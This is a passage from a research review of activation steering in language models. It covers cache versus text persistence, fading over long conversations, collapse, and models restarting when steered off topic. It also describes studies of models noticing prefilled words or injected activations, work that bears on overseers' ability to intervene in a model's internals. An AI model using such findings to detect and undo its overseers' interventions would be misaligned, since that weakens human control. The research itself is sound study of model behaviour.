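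The measurement at the next step has a more basic limitation. Morise trained the layer-16 autoencoder on that layer's output. If the steering vector is also added at the output, it changes cache entries only in the layers above 16. With the text fixed, it then cannot affect the next token's state at layer 16, however much it affects that token in higher layers, so the measured effect was bound to be small. Measuring the next token at layers 20 to 31 would have tested whether the cache carries the effect forward, but Morise measured those layers only at the steered token.

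Morise recommends repeated steering, while Zhu and Zhu find that it is often unnecessary. Their measurements don't contradict each other, because Morise measured an internal state one token later, and Zhu and Zhu scored whole answers that had been free to develop. A single changed word may hardly alter the state at the next token and still turn a helpful answer into a refusal 50 tokens later. Vitenko's replay also fits Zhu and Zhu's results if the words carry most of the effect forward.

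### Removing the vector at a later layer

Another test looked at whether, at an earlier stage, the model turns the added vector into something that no longer depends on it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two models on simple word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish or putting verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so they no longer showed the task correctly. Adding a vector at the last prompt token restored much of the correct behaviour.

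They then added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had converted the vector's effect into an independent representation of the task, the model should still have translated the word. In all 14 cases tested, it did so only when the subtraction came late. Much of the effect survived only from layers 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 18 to 25 in Llama-3.1-8B. By that depth, unrelated vectors of similar size had also begun to affect the answer, so even the late survival is hard to interpret as a stable representation of the task.

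The size of the vectors is further evidence that successful steering at these layers did not recreate a state the model would normally reach by itself. The vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations for shuffled and correct examples. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that length, their effect fell to less than 2 per cent of the effect of restoring the correct activations at every remaining layer.

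This counts against one version of Zhu and Zhu's first explanation, in which a brief push quickly puts the model into a self-sustaining state. But it provides little evidence about later tokens, because it concerns the layers that one token passes through during a single forward pass. In ordinary one-token steering, nobody subtracts the vector, so the push can leave altered entries for later tokens to use even if no layer converts it into anything else.

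### A hidden change that later tokens do use

Shih and colleagues also report a clear case of a model using an altered cache. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which the model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. After the correct bit appeared in the text, they changed the model's activation at that token to represent the opposite bit, leaving the visible token unchanged.

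The edit would make no difference to the next state if the model relied on the words, but if it relied on the altered activation, it would apply the next move to the wrong bit. The model mostly relied on the activation. The next state followed the edited bit in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, so the edit hadn't simply forced a particular output.

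The model writes the next state at a later position, so the change had to reach it through attention. Shih and colleagues traced part of this path. Under the first set of rules, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed about 94 per cent of the effect. Under the second, no single connection mattered as much, but blocking four connections together removed about 69 per cent.

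They then let the model write its own sequence of states and edited one bit partway through. Under the second set of rules, about 86 per cent of answers still followed the edited bit at each of the next three states, and 85 per cent of final answers agreed with it. Under the first set, 66 per cent followed the edit at the next state and 72 per cent agreed with it at the end. These figures cover only answers that were correct up to the edit, which was fewer than half of them under the first set of rules.

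The cache need not have carried the effect through every step. It was essential for the first step, when the text still showed the original bit. Once the model had written the next state, the text contained the changed value, and later states could follow from that.

Training made a large difference. The original model and a version fine-tuned only on final answers both performed at chance on this test. The successful model had learned to write each state and compute the next one from it, so attending to the edited token was useful. Few tokens in ordinary prose have such a definite role, although the last token of a prompt may come close. Later tokens may depend heavily on a few altered entries and not on most others, which could reconcile this result with Vitenko's.

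### When to intervene

Zhu and Zhu always began intervening at the last prompt token. Their results are compatible with the idea that a single intervention works best at the very start of an answer, before earlier text constrains what the model writes next, but they did not try the same one-token intervention later, say at token 200. They also compared short spans with strengths that decline over time, including one that falls as exp(−t/128), to about 2 per cent of its initial value after 512 tokens. The gradual schedules gave better control in several settings but did not consistently preserve accuracy as well. Every schedule in that comparison was at full strength or free to act from the beginning, so it tests how quickly to stop intervening rather than when to start.

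Vitenko edited a written description of a model's activation so that it predicted a moment of doubt, and derived a steering vector from the edit. Vitenko added the vector once, at a paragraph break before an ordinary paragraph, and let the model write another 60 tokens. The next paragraph opened with doubt in 35.1 per cent of cases, up from 8.8 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction, just before the model was about to write "Wait", reduced the share from 96.5 to 74.2 per cent. Both interventions were effective even late in the reasoning because they came just before the choice they were meant to influence.

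In the tense experiment by Klerings and colleagues, the right time to intervene was also just before the choice of tense, one token into the answer. For refusals, it may be the last prompt token, because the first word of the answer often determines whether the model refuses.

The starting point matters less when steering continues. In a trial with 200 questions, Vitenko began steering at the first paragraph break or after 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Steered answers were 44 to 52 per cent shorter than unsteered ones wherever steering began, and starting earlier or later gave no consistent benefit. Unsteered answers averaged nearly 3,900 tokens, so even the latest start left many paragraph breaks at which to steer. The result cannot be extended to steering applied only once, which is not repeated at later breaks.

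### An experiment to separate the cache from the words

The plain-text format task from Zhu and Zhu is a good way to decide between the two explanations, because the steering comes at the start and the behaviour appears at the end. The researcher generates two answers to each problem, one after steering the last prompt token and one without steering. She keeps the problems where the steered answer ends in plain text and the unsteered one ends in a box. She then cuts both answers just before the last line and discards any pair in which the reasoning already mentions or uses either format.

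Next she combines each text with each kind of cache. To remove the steering from a cache, she has to rebuild all of it, because entries after the last prompt token may depend on the altered one. To put the unsteered text with a steered cache, she steers the last prompt token and then prefills the unsteered reasoning. The two explanations now make different predictions:

| Words of the reasoning | Cache | Last line if the words carry the effect | Last line if the cache carries it |
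|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | Steered | Plain | Plain |
| Steered | Unsteered | Plain | Boxed |
| Unsteered | Steered | Boxed | Plain |
| Unsteered | Unsteered | Boxed | Boxed |

She can prefill "The answer is" in all four cases and compare the probability that a box comes next, which avoids adding new differences in the text. This also focuses the measurement on the few tokens that matter, whereas an average over the whole answer might hide a large effect. If the second and third rows both move somewhat towards plain text, both routes contribute, and the four rows together show whether the routes reinforce each other.

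Repeating the test with the intervention stopped after 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 tokens would show when the text alone becomes enough to sustain the effect. After one token, the steered text may differ from the unsteered text by a single word or not at all, so the words can carry little of the effect, and rebuilding the cache should largely remove it. If rebuilding the cache after 20 tokens makes no difference, the opening sentence is already enough to sustain the effect. If rebuilding it after 500 tokens still removes the effect, that would be strong evidence that the model is relying on what it stored during steering.

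## Steering kept on through long answers and many turns

If the researcher keeps steering, every new token gets a fresh push on top of what the cache and the text already carry. It seems to follow that the effect must last. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, describe steering with an equation that shows what this conclusion takes for granted. Let sₜ be the alignment at token t, meaning how far the activation points in the desired direction, in standard deviations from its typical value. They assume that

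sₜ₊₁ = φ·sₜ + (1 − φ)·β₀ + g·mₜ + noise

Here φ is the fraction of the alignment that carries over to the next token, β₀ is the level without steering, and g is the gain from steering one token. mₜ is 1 when the researcher steers and 0 otherwise. With φ = 0.8, g = 0.3 and β₀ = 0, the first steered token raises the alignment to 0.3 and the second to 0.54. The alignment keeps rising with each steered token and levels off at g / (1 − φ) = 1.5.

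Under this equation, the effect of constant steering neither fades nor builds up. For it to fade while the steering continues, one of the constants has to change as the text grows. For example, each push might have less effect, or the model's unsteered tendency might move further from the target. Eshraghi and colleagues treat the constants as fixed because they want to control a single generation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the constants stay fixed over thousands of tokens or twenty turns.

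### One long answer

Vitenko's method adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer. Vitenko cites Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that steering at every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation. If something similar happened within one answer, the shorter reasoning Vitenko wanted might occur because steering had damaged the model and made it stop reasoning early.

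To check, Vitenko ran Qwen3-1.7B on 120 questions, 111 of them from GSM8K and the rest from mathematics competitions, with a limit of 6,144 tokens. One set of answers had no steering. In another, Vitenko steered against doubt at every paragraph break, with a vector as long as the activation it was added to. A control set received a random vector of the same length at the same places. Vitenko then numbered the paragraphs in each answer and counted how many opened with a doubt marker such as "Wait":

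| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering against doubt | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The middle column doesn't rise towards the bottom, as it would if the steering wore off. The random vector had almost no effect on doubt, so the suppression came from the vector's direction and not just from disturbing the model at those places. The text didn't deteriorate either. Repetition fell during the steered answers, and paragraphs stayed about the same length in all three conditions.

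A column of zeros doesn't rule out some weakening of the steering, though. On 400 harder questions, Vitenko found that full-strength steering removed 89.9 per cent of doubt paragraphs and half-strength steering removed 83.0 per cent. If a vector lost half its strength late in an answer, doubt might therefore increase only a little, and few answers are long enough to show the increase.

The count also covers only English markers. When Vitenko banned the model from writing the common doubt words, it kept checking its work in Chinese in at least one answer, and the counter recorded no markers. Steering can also cause the model to switch into Chinese, as it did in 37 per cent of answers to competition questions. This probably matters less in the position test, where the questions were mostly easy, but a researcher who suppresses a behaviour should check that it has not come back in another form.

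Another of Vitenko's experiments avoids comparing different questions at late positions. On each of 387 questions, the model reasoned normally until it had given the same provisional answer four times in a row, typically after about 540 tokens. Vitenko then continued from that same text with and without steering. The model reasoned for another 2,388 tokens on average without steering and 588 with it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 53.2 and 53.0 per cent. Steering therefore still shortens reasoning when it begins partway through, although the total length does not show whether its influence stayed steady to the end.

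Adding the opposite vector at full strength increased doubt, as expected, by nearly 200 doubt paragraphs per answer. But 55 per cent of the answers hit the token limit, against 0.75 per cent without steering, and accuracy fell by 5 points. At a quarter of that strength, the vector nearly doubled the amount of doubt without a clear loss of accuracy. Steering on the same kind of schedule can therefore give stable control in one direction but cause runaway text in the opposite direction.

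### When the text breaks down

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, presented at ICML in 2026, systematically examines such failures in Llama-3.1-8B across seven behaviours relevant to alignment. Contrastive activation addition is ordinary steering with a difference of averages. The study distinguishes repetition collapse, where the model gets stuck on the same words, from truncation collapse, where the answer is cut short. Collapse could set in abruptly, and how easily it did so depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector pushed towards or away from it. A strength that is safe for one behaviour may therefore not be safe for another.

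When some steered answers end early, the measured persistence of the effect depends on how the researcher scores the missing text. Suppose 100 steered answers all score 60 for the target behaviour at token 50, and by token 300, 30 have ended while the other 70 still score 60. Averaging only the remaining answers gives 60, so the effect appears not to have faded. Counting the missing text as zero gives 42, a drop of 30 per cent. Repetition doesn't create this problem because there is still text to score. If the 30 answers had instead got stuck on an irrelevant phrase, they would score zero and the average would be 42.

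In all these cases the effect is unchanged in 70 answers and the other 30 have failed. Neither average conveys that.

A longer answer is more likely to collapse even if the risk at each token stays constant. If that risk is 0.1 per cent, about 10 per cent of answers will have collapsed by token 100 and 63 per cent by token 1,000. A rising share of collapsed answers is therefore weak evidence that the damage from steering accumulates. To show accumulation, a researcher would have to find that answers still intact at token 900 are more likely to collapse in the next 100 tokens than answers are in their first 100.

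There are still reasons to expect some accumulation. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) reviews several explanations of why language models repeat themselves, with or without steering. One is self-reinforcing feedback, where a phrase becomes more likely to recur once it has appeared. Others involve the structure of token probabilities or repetition in the training data. The paper itself attributes repetition to the model's internal states becoming confined to a narrow region. If feedback is the cause, steering may only need to produce the first repetition or two, and the loop could continue after the researcher switches the steering off.

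A natural remedy is to steer less. In the ICML study, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the intended effect. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reached for a similar solution after constant steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature made Gemma-2 models produce output such as "Since" over and over. Xie reduces the strength as the answer proceeds:

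αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the steering strength falls from 600 at the first token to 75 at the second and about 0.8 at the ninth, which is close to steering only the first few tokens. Xie used this schedule for mathematical reasoning, where the first step may influence all the later ones. For instructions that must hold for the whole answer, such as writing in lower case, Xie kept the strength constant.

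These remedies change both how much the researcher steers and when. Eshraghi and colleagues separate the two by fixing the vector, the strength and the fraction of tokens they steer, so that only the choice of tokens varies. One of their rules picks the tokens whose activations are least aligned with the target. Another also takes recent history into account. It steers each token with probability

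pₜ = p₀ + κₚeₜ + κᵢēₜ

where eₜ is the current shortfall in alignment and ēₜ is a running average of recent shortfalls. Take p₀ = 0.2, κₚ = 0.1 and κᵢ = 0.3, and let the running average give the newest token a weight of 0.1. A single token that falls short by 1, after a stretch with no shortfall, raises the probability of steering to 0.33. After 20 such tokens in a row it is 0.56. The rule therefore reacts mildly to a stray word and more strongly when the text is drifting away from the target.

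For the same number of steered tokens, these two rules shifted behaviour more than the alternatives and preserved fluency best. The rule with memory did best when few tokens were steered. The experiments, which covered two models and three targets, are good evidence that the choice of tokens to steer matters. They also suggest that much of the force of constant steering is applied to tokens that were already on target.

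### Ten turns with an adaptive vector

Conversations add text that the steered model did not write. At the start of each turn, the software must also either keep the cache from earlier turns or discard it and process the whole conversation again. If it reprocesses the conversation and steers only newly generated tokens, it computes the new cache entries for the model's earlier replies without steering, even though steering was nominally on throughout.

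*DIAL* describes a method that should be well suited to long conversations, because a small add-on network works out a new adjustment at every token. The researcher gives this network an instruction, such as to write like Shakespeare, and a level α that determines how strongly the model should follow it. The network learns from the unmodified model's own predictions with and without the instruction:

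P_α ∝ P_without^(1−α) × P_with^α

Suppose the next word can be either "thou" or "you". The model gives "thou" a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.4 with it. At α = 1 the target for "thou" is 0.4. At α = 2, "thou" gets 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and "you" gets 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4, so the target for "thou" is 0.8 after the two values are rescaled to sum to 1. At α = 0.5 it is about 0.21.

During generation, the add-on network compares the current activation with the instruction and with the 16 most recent altered activations, then chooses a direction u and a threshold τ. If the activation's component along u is already at least τ, the network doesn't change the activation. Otherwise it adds just enough of u to reach τ, then adjusts the activation's length. With a threshold of 5, for example, it adds 2 to a component of 3 and leaves a component of 6 unchanged. Because the network rereads the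 instruction for every token, the instruction doesn't get further away as the answer grows, as it would in an ordinary prompt.

The effect of steering still declined in a ten-turn test. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the concept fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth, compared with 0.16 without steering or a written instruction. The preceding conversation accounts for much of the loss, because the model scored 0.65 higher on the same later requests when it answered them on their own. But steering did far better than a written instruction, which had almost no effect by turn ten.

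With the fading formula, these figures give a rough half-life. Assume that the unsteered score is 0.16 throughout. The effect is then 1.13 − 0.16 = 0.97 at turn two and 0.69 − 0.16 = 0.53 at turn ten, eight turns later:

0.97 · ρ⁸ = 0.53, so ρ ≈ 0.927

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln 0.927 ≈ 9 turns

This fit is only an illustration, because a curve with two free constants can pass through any two points. The formula predicts an effect of about 0.25 at turn twenty, while a straight line predicts none and a curve that had already levelled off predicts 0.53. If each of the two scores could be off by 0.05, the half-life could be anywhere from about 7 to 12 turns. Choosing between these curves would require scores from every turn of a longer conversation.

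One possible reason for the decline is that the add-on network was trained only on single replies, so a long conversation may produce activations for which it never learned the right adjustment. Alternatively, the adjustment may be as good as before, but the later layers attend to the whole conversation, and the additional context may counteract it. Retraining the network on conversations should help in the first case but might do little in the second.

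### Twenty turns with a cleaner vector

The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (CCS) is much simpler at run time. It adds one fixed direction to the activation of every token the model generates, scaled to that activation's length. Before generation, CCS removes unwanted content from the vector. If the examples of a concept come mostly from cooking texts, an ordinary difference of averages will contain some cooking as well as the concept, and steering with it will add both at every token.

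CCS looks for directions along which the target examples vary a lot and the examples of other concepts vary little. For a target t it computes

A = Sₜ − r × (average of S over the other concepts)

where each S is a matrix of how widely a concept's activations scatter around a shared centre, and r sets how heavily to penalise scatter in the other concepts. It keeps the directions in which A is largest and drops the rest of the vector.

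Suppose the ordinary vector is (3, 4), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is cooking. The target examples have a scatter of 10 in the concept direction and 17 in the cooking direction, while the other examples have 1 and 20. With r = 1, A is 10 − 1 = 9 in the concept direction and 17 − 20 = −3 in the cooking direction. If CCS keeps one direction, it keeps the concept, and the vector becomes (3, 0), losing the cooking component that had been the larger of the two.

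A test with ten concepts suggests that this filtering works as intended. When about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics, steering with an unfiltered vector scored 46 per cent lower than with a balanced set, while CCS scored 12 per cent lower. The ranking of methods from a study with 23 human raters matched the judge model's ranking, so the advantage of CCS does not appear to be specific to that judge.

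Over the 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, replies steered with CCS lost some fluency but kept expressing the concept. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93 to 80 per cent. That share fell from 36 to 10 per cent with contrastive activation addition, and from 91 to 71 per cent with a system prompt, which stays at the start of the conversation.

Contrastive activation addition started with a low score and kept just over a quarter of it over 20 turns. It was also much weaker than CCS in single answers, so its 20-turn result partly reflects a vector that never worked well. The combined score cannot distinguish fading, where later replies lose the concept, from breakdown, where they lose fluency.

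Filtering may help more in a conversation than in a single answer. A stray cooking component in the vector does little harm while the user is asking about food, but more when the subject changes to tax. That would explain why CCS maintained its concept so well. But the topic experiment scored only single answers, so it shows that filtering improves the vector, not that filtering made the effect last.

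### Roles and prompts over thirty turns

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) ran the longest of these conversations in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, where they wanted models to keep up an occupational role such as mergers lawyer or professor of corporate law. To build a steering vector, they recorded a model's activations while it answered questions under a role prompt, subtracted its activations on the same questions under the default prompt, and averaged the differences. They added this vector while the model wrote each reply but not while it read the prompt, so the vector could not affect the first token of each reply.

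They compared the vector alone, the role prompt alone and both together, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored how well each reply fitted the role, and in the main test they compared how quickly these scores declined over 30 turns. In a second test they compared the share of replies over a range of turns that were both fully in role and coherent. This can show a lasting gap between two conditions even when they decline at the same speed.

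The role lasted no longer with steering than with prompting in either model. In Qwen, it faded at about the same rate with the vector as with the prompt. Using both gave a higher score at first, but the score then fell to the level of the prompt alone. In Llama, the combination declined as fast as the prompt alone and scored higher only in the last five turns, a difference that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues consider suggestive at most.

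In Llama, the vector alone had a lower success rate than the prompt throughout the conversation. Its effect seemed to persist better, but it started at 11.1 per cent, against 44.4 per cent for the prompt, so it had less room to fall. If both rates halved, the vector would lose less than 6 points and the prompt about 22, although both would have lost the same proportion.

Llama responded weakly to steering even though its vectors were reliable. Repeated extractions gave almost the same direction each time, and the vectors for different roles were easy to tell apart. In single answers, steering raised the success rate by at most 7 points in Llama and by up to 22.8 points in Qwen.

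Prompts also lose influence over a conversation, which complicates comparisons with steering. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models can drift from a system prompt within eight rounds of dialogue. In the ten-turn DIAL test, the instruction had almost no effect by the end. In the CCS study, 71 per cent of replies with the system prompt still met both criteria after 20 turns. The two studies used different models, scores and instructions, so the gap doesn't show that one way of prompting is better. However, it does mean that steering can outlast a prompt more easily in some experiments than in others.

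### Steering only the tokens that need it

In all these conversations, the researcher steers the model in a cooperative or neutral context. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering in a hostile one. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it towards honesty or compassion. The harmful instruction stays in the context for the whole conversation, so it would push the model back towards the prompted behaviour if the steering weakened.

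They compared constant steering with two selective methods. Both selective methods measure where a token's activation lies along the steering direction and change it only if it is on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0 and two tokens are at −1 and 0.5. Constant steering with a strength of 2 moves them to 1 and 2.5. Both selective methods leave the second token at 0.5. The first method moves the low token to a fixed target, say 2, while the second reflects it across the threshold to 1. With reflection, a token just below the threshold hardly moves.

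A steered copy of the model played the assistant, and an unsteered copy played the user. In 20 scenarios about honesty, the assistant had made a serious mistake in its work, and the user asked about a different aspect of it on each of five turns. In 40 conversations about compassion, the user was in distress and sought support over ten turns.

Herbster and colleagues found that constant steering produced much more repetition than the selective methods, both within replies and between turns, while the selective methods maintained the intended honesty or compassion. They measured repetition between turns by the share of a reply's sentences that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn, and by the share of a reply's distinct four-token sequences that appeared in earlier turns. Both measures tend to rise as the conversation gets longer because there is more earlier text to match, so the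 researchers also report them for unsteered conversations.

A model that repeats itself from turn to turn can be mistaken for one whose steering has lasted, as can a model that loops within one answer. A model that copies the same compassionate sentence into every reply will probably keep scoring well on compassion. The honesty test is less vulnerable to this because each turn contains a new question, which an honest sentence copied from an earlier turn would often fail to answer.

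### Why some effects held and others did not

The results fall into no simple order:

| Study | Tokens steered | Length of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko | Paragraph breaks, about 3–5% of tokens | One long answer | No fading found |
| *DIAL* | Depends on the level; most tokens at high levels | 10 turns | Effect fell by almost half |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Every generated token | 20 turns | Concept held; fluency fell |
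| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | Every generated token after the first | 30 turns | Role faded, as with a prompt |
| Herbster and colleagues, constant | Every token | 5 or 10 turns | Much repetition |
| Herbster and colleagues, selective | Only tokens below a threshold | 5 or 10 turns | Behaviour held; less repetition |

The share of tokens steered seems to predict text quality better than it predicts whether the effect lasts. CCS steered every token and its concept held for 20 turns, but the occupational roles faded under a similar schedule. The two clearest signs of deterioration, the falling fluency with CCS and the repetition with constant steering, both came from steering every token. Vitenko suggests that the edits did not accumulate because the steering was sparse. That is plausible, but the position test had no condition with the same vector at every token.

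The comparison by Herbster and colleagues comes closest to testing this explanation across turns. But their selective methods differ from constant steering in the size of each push as well as the number of tokens steered, and the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each method. Eshraghi and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly by holding the strength and the number of steered tokens fixed, but they tested only single generations. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that steering tokens already on target does avoidable damage, though it is less clear how much of that damage builds up over a conversation.

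Steering strength has a well-tested effect on single answers. In one set of DIAL experiments on Ministral-8B, raising the level to 2 brought the average score for expressing a persona to 86.7 out of 100, about the same as a written instruction, but coherence was only 44.7, against 78.2 with the instruction. Text with such low coherence leaves little margin for further deterioration. Yet strength cannot be the whole explanation, since Vitenko's vectors were as long as the activations, and the steered text stayed orderly in one direction but ran on to the length limit in the other. None of the conversation studies reports how the rate of fading changes when only the strength changes, which a test of this explanation would require.

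The tasks differ too. Vitenko's steering succeeds when the model expresses no doubt, and it acts at the exact point where a doubt would begin. A model that has to sound like a lawyer must do so recognisably in every reply, whatever the user asks. Keeping a behaviour out may well be easier to sustain than producing one, and if so, we could infer little about steering schedules from the contrast between Vitenko's result and the fading roles.

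These methods share a weakness, which is that they were all tuned on short answers. The DIAL network was trained on single replies, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues calibrated their vectors on separate questions, and Herbster and colleagues chose their settings from single-turn results, requiring each setting to keep at least 90 per cent of the coherence of normal, well-behaved answers. Constant steering met that standard, but it made the model repeat itself heavily in conversation. This is direct evidence that a setting can pass a single-turn check and still cause trouble later. It doesn't show that constant steering must fail, because Herbster and colleagues did not tune it on whole conversations, and a lower strength chosen that way might have kept the behaviour with much less repetition.

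## Self-correction while the steering is still on

Steered roles and personas faded over many turns of conversation. Steering can also stop working within a single answer. In the probability example, the model interrupted its discussion of body positions with "Wait, I made a mistake!" while the vector was still active. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the model recovers from irrelevant steering without outside help.

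Two processes could lead to a restart. The vector might leave a trace inside the network that the model can detect directly, or the model might respond to the off-topic words it has just written, as it would to the same words from any other source.

### Setting up the conflict

McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions, darn a sock or fold a fitted sheet. For each answer, they added the direction of a randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. To keep the steering unrelated to the question, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to it. Where features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because a feature labelled "Hawaiian tourism itinerary descriptions" produces text that is clearly out of place in an explanation of fractions, while a feature for diplomatic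 refusals may not.

The results therefore apply to steering with obvious effects. A vector that made the model slightly more flattering might never produce a sentence odd enough to make the model restart.

They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100. Most first attempts either stayed largely on topic or derailed completely, so few scored near 30. If on-topic attempts scored 90 and derailed ones 5, for example, an average of 30 would mean that about 29 per cent had stayed on topic. On-topic attempts need no correction, but they still count towards the total when the restart rate is a share of all answers.

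Two other choices may have affected that rate. The sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50 of 80, but the researchers steered at layer 33, where recoveries were easier to interpret. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model can counteract it. They also used a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. The penalty reduces looping, but it also makes a model that has written "sitting" and "standing" several times slightly more likely to use other words.

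### How often the model restarts

Of 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B, 7.4 per cent contained a restart. In 3.8 per cent of all answers, the last attempt also scored higher than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three of Google's Gemma-2 models each restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of answers, and fewer than 1 per cent of their answers both restarted and improved. The smallest Gemma restarted only five times in nearly 5,000 answers. The five models differ in training and architecture as well as size, so the gap doesn't show that greater size causes more restarts.

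Restarts also occur without autoencoder features. In another test, McKenzie and colleagues made vectors from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and 3.6 per cent of 278 answers restarted and improved (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 6.5 per cent).

Llama-3.3-70B scored higher after 51 per cent of its restarts, but this could happen even if it were no better at staying on topic after a restart than before it. Suppose the model restarts only after derailing, and each new attempt is another random draw under the same steering. With the invented scores above, about 29 per cent of new attempts would land on topic by chance. Some of the others would beat the first attempt by a point or two, and any rise counts as an improvement. If half of them did, the total would be about 65 per cent.

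Restarts also depend on the strength of the steering. A separate test used the same strength for every feature and varied it in ten steps. Restarts were most common slightly below the strength that gave an average of 30 points, since weaker steering leaves little to correct and stronger steering makes the text repetitive. Even at this peak, only 2.7 per cent of answers contained a restart, because a single strength is too high for some features and too low for others. That is roughly six of the 226 or so answers at that step, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

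Steering caused the restarts, since none of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained one. But those answers averaged 90.9 points and had little to correct, so this control cannot show whether the model responds to the vector itself or to the bad text that steering produces.

### The same words without the steering

To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues used their prefill test, in which the unsteered model continues from a fragment of a steered, off-topic answer. They tried fragments of four lengths, and the same judge looked for restarts and scored each attempt:

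| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500-character fragment | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
| No steering, 1,100-character fragment | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| No steering, 1,500-character fragment | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| No steering, 2,000-character fragment | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steering throughout, no fragment | Count not preserved | 2–3% | About 50% |

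Off-topic words alone are enough to trigger a restart, so a model doesn't have to detect the vector to restart. Such detection could still play a smaller role in the steered runs. The vector might help the model recognize that something is wrong while also hindering a restart, for example by making "beach" a more likely next word than "Wait".

The difference between the restart rates is harder to interpret because every prefilled answer begins off topic, whereas some of the steered answers in the last row may have stayed on topic throughout. The comparison also covers only questions that produced long off-topic answers, which tends to exclude cases where the model restarted early. McKenzie and colleagues say this is why the rate is 2 to 3 per cent here but 7.4 per cent in the main experiment. Continuing each fragment twice, once with steering and once without, would give a closer comparison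 because both runs would have the same text to correct.

Second attempts are less successful when the steering stays on because it keeps pushing them off topic. This would explain the stray reference to Snell's law in the probability answer after the restart.

At least 86 per cent of the prefilled answers contained no restart, even though they began with 500 or more characters of irrelevant text and no steering vector was applied. Some of these answers may have returned to the question without comment and others may have continued on the wrong subject, but the judge doesn't distinguish between them.

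### Whether models disown text they did not choose

The prefill result doesn't show what the model compares the off-topic words with. The model could attend to the question again and compute that body positions are irrelevant to it. It could also compare the words with an answer it began to form while processing the question, which would still be in the cache.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the second possibility on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked on the next turn whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

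Lindsey then repeated the exchange after adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the forced word. The model called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Lindsey also tried a vector for a different word, to control for the disturbance itself. Adding the "bread" vector later, when the model was asked whether the word was an accident, didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared, not only on rereading the transcript.

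The same comparison could explain the restarts under steering. McKenzie and colleagues steered the tokens of the answer but not the question, so the cache for the question still reflects the answer the model would normally have begun to prepare, such as an explanation of probability. The same is true in the prefill control. In both cases, off-topic words would conflict with the stored preparation, and the model could restart without any access to the vector. If so, steering the question as well as the answer should make restarts rarer, just as the early "bread" vector made the model accept "bread".

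Lindsey asked a direct question about a single word, which is quite different from a model spontaneously abandoning a paragraph. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) is a closer match. G. and Lindsey studied Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the model that restarted most. They used pairs of prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and a version that asked about haggis. When they started the answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is" and asked the model whether that opening was its own, it usually answered correctly.

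They then replaced the cached keys and values for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt. The opening now matched the stored request, and the model stopped reporting a prefill. In the five subject areas where prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the answer "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a food and they swapped in the cache for haggis, it could wrongly report a prefill.

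It was enough to change the cache after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. G. and Lindsey infer that the model makes this comparison only when it is about to report the result. If Llama-3.3-70B is similar, it may have the information to recognise off-topic text in most steered answers but use that information only occasionally, because nobody has asked it to. That would help explain why so many off-topic answers contain no restart.

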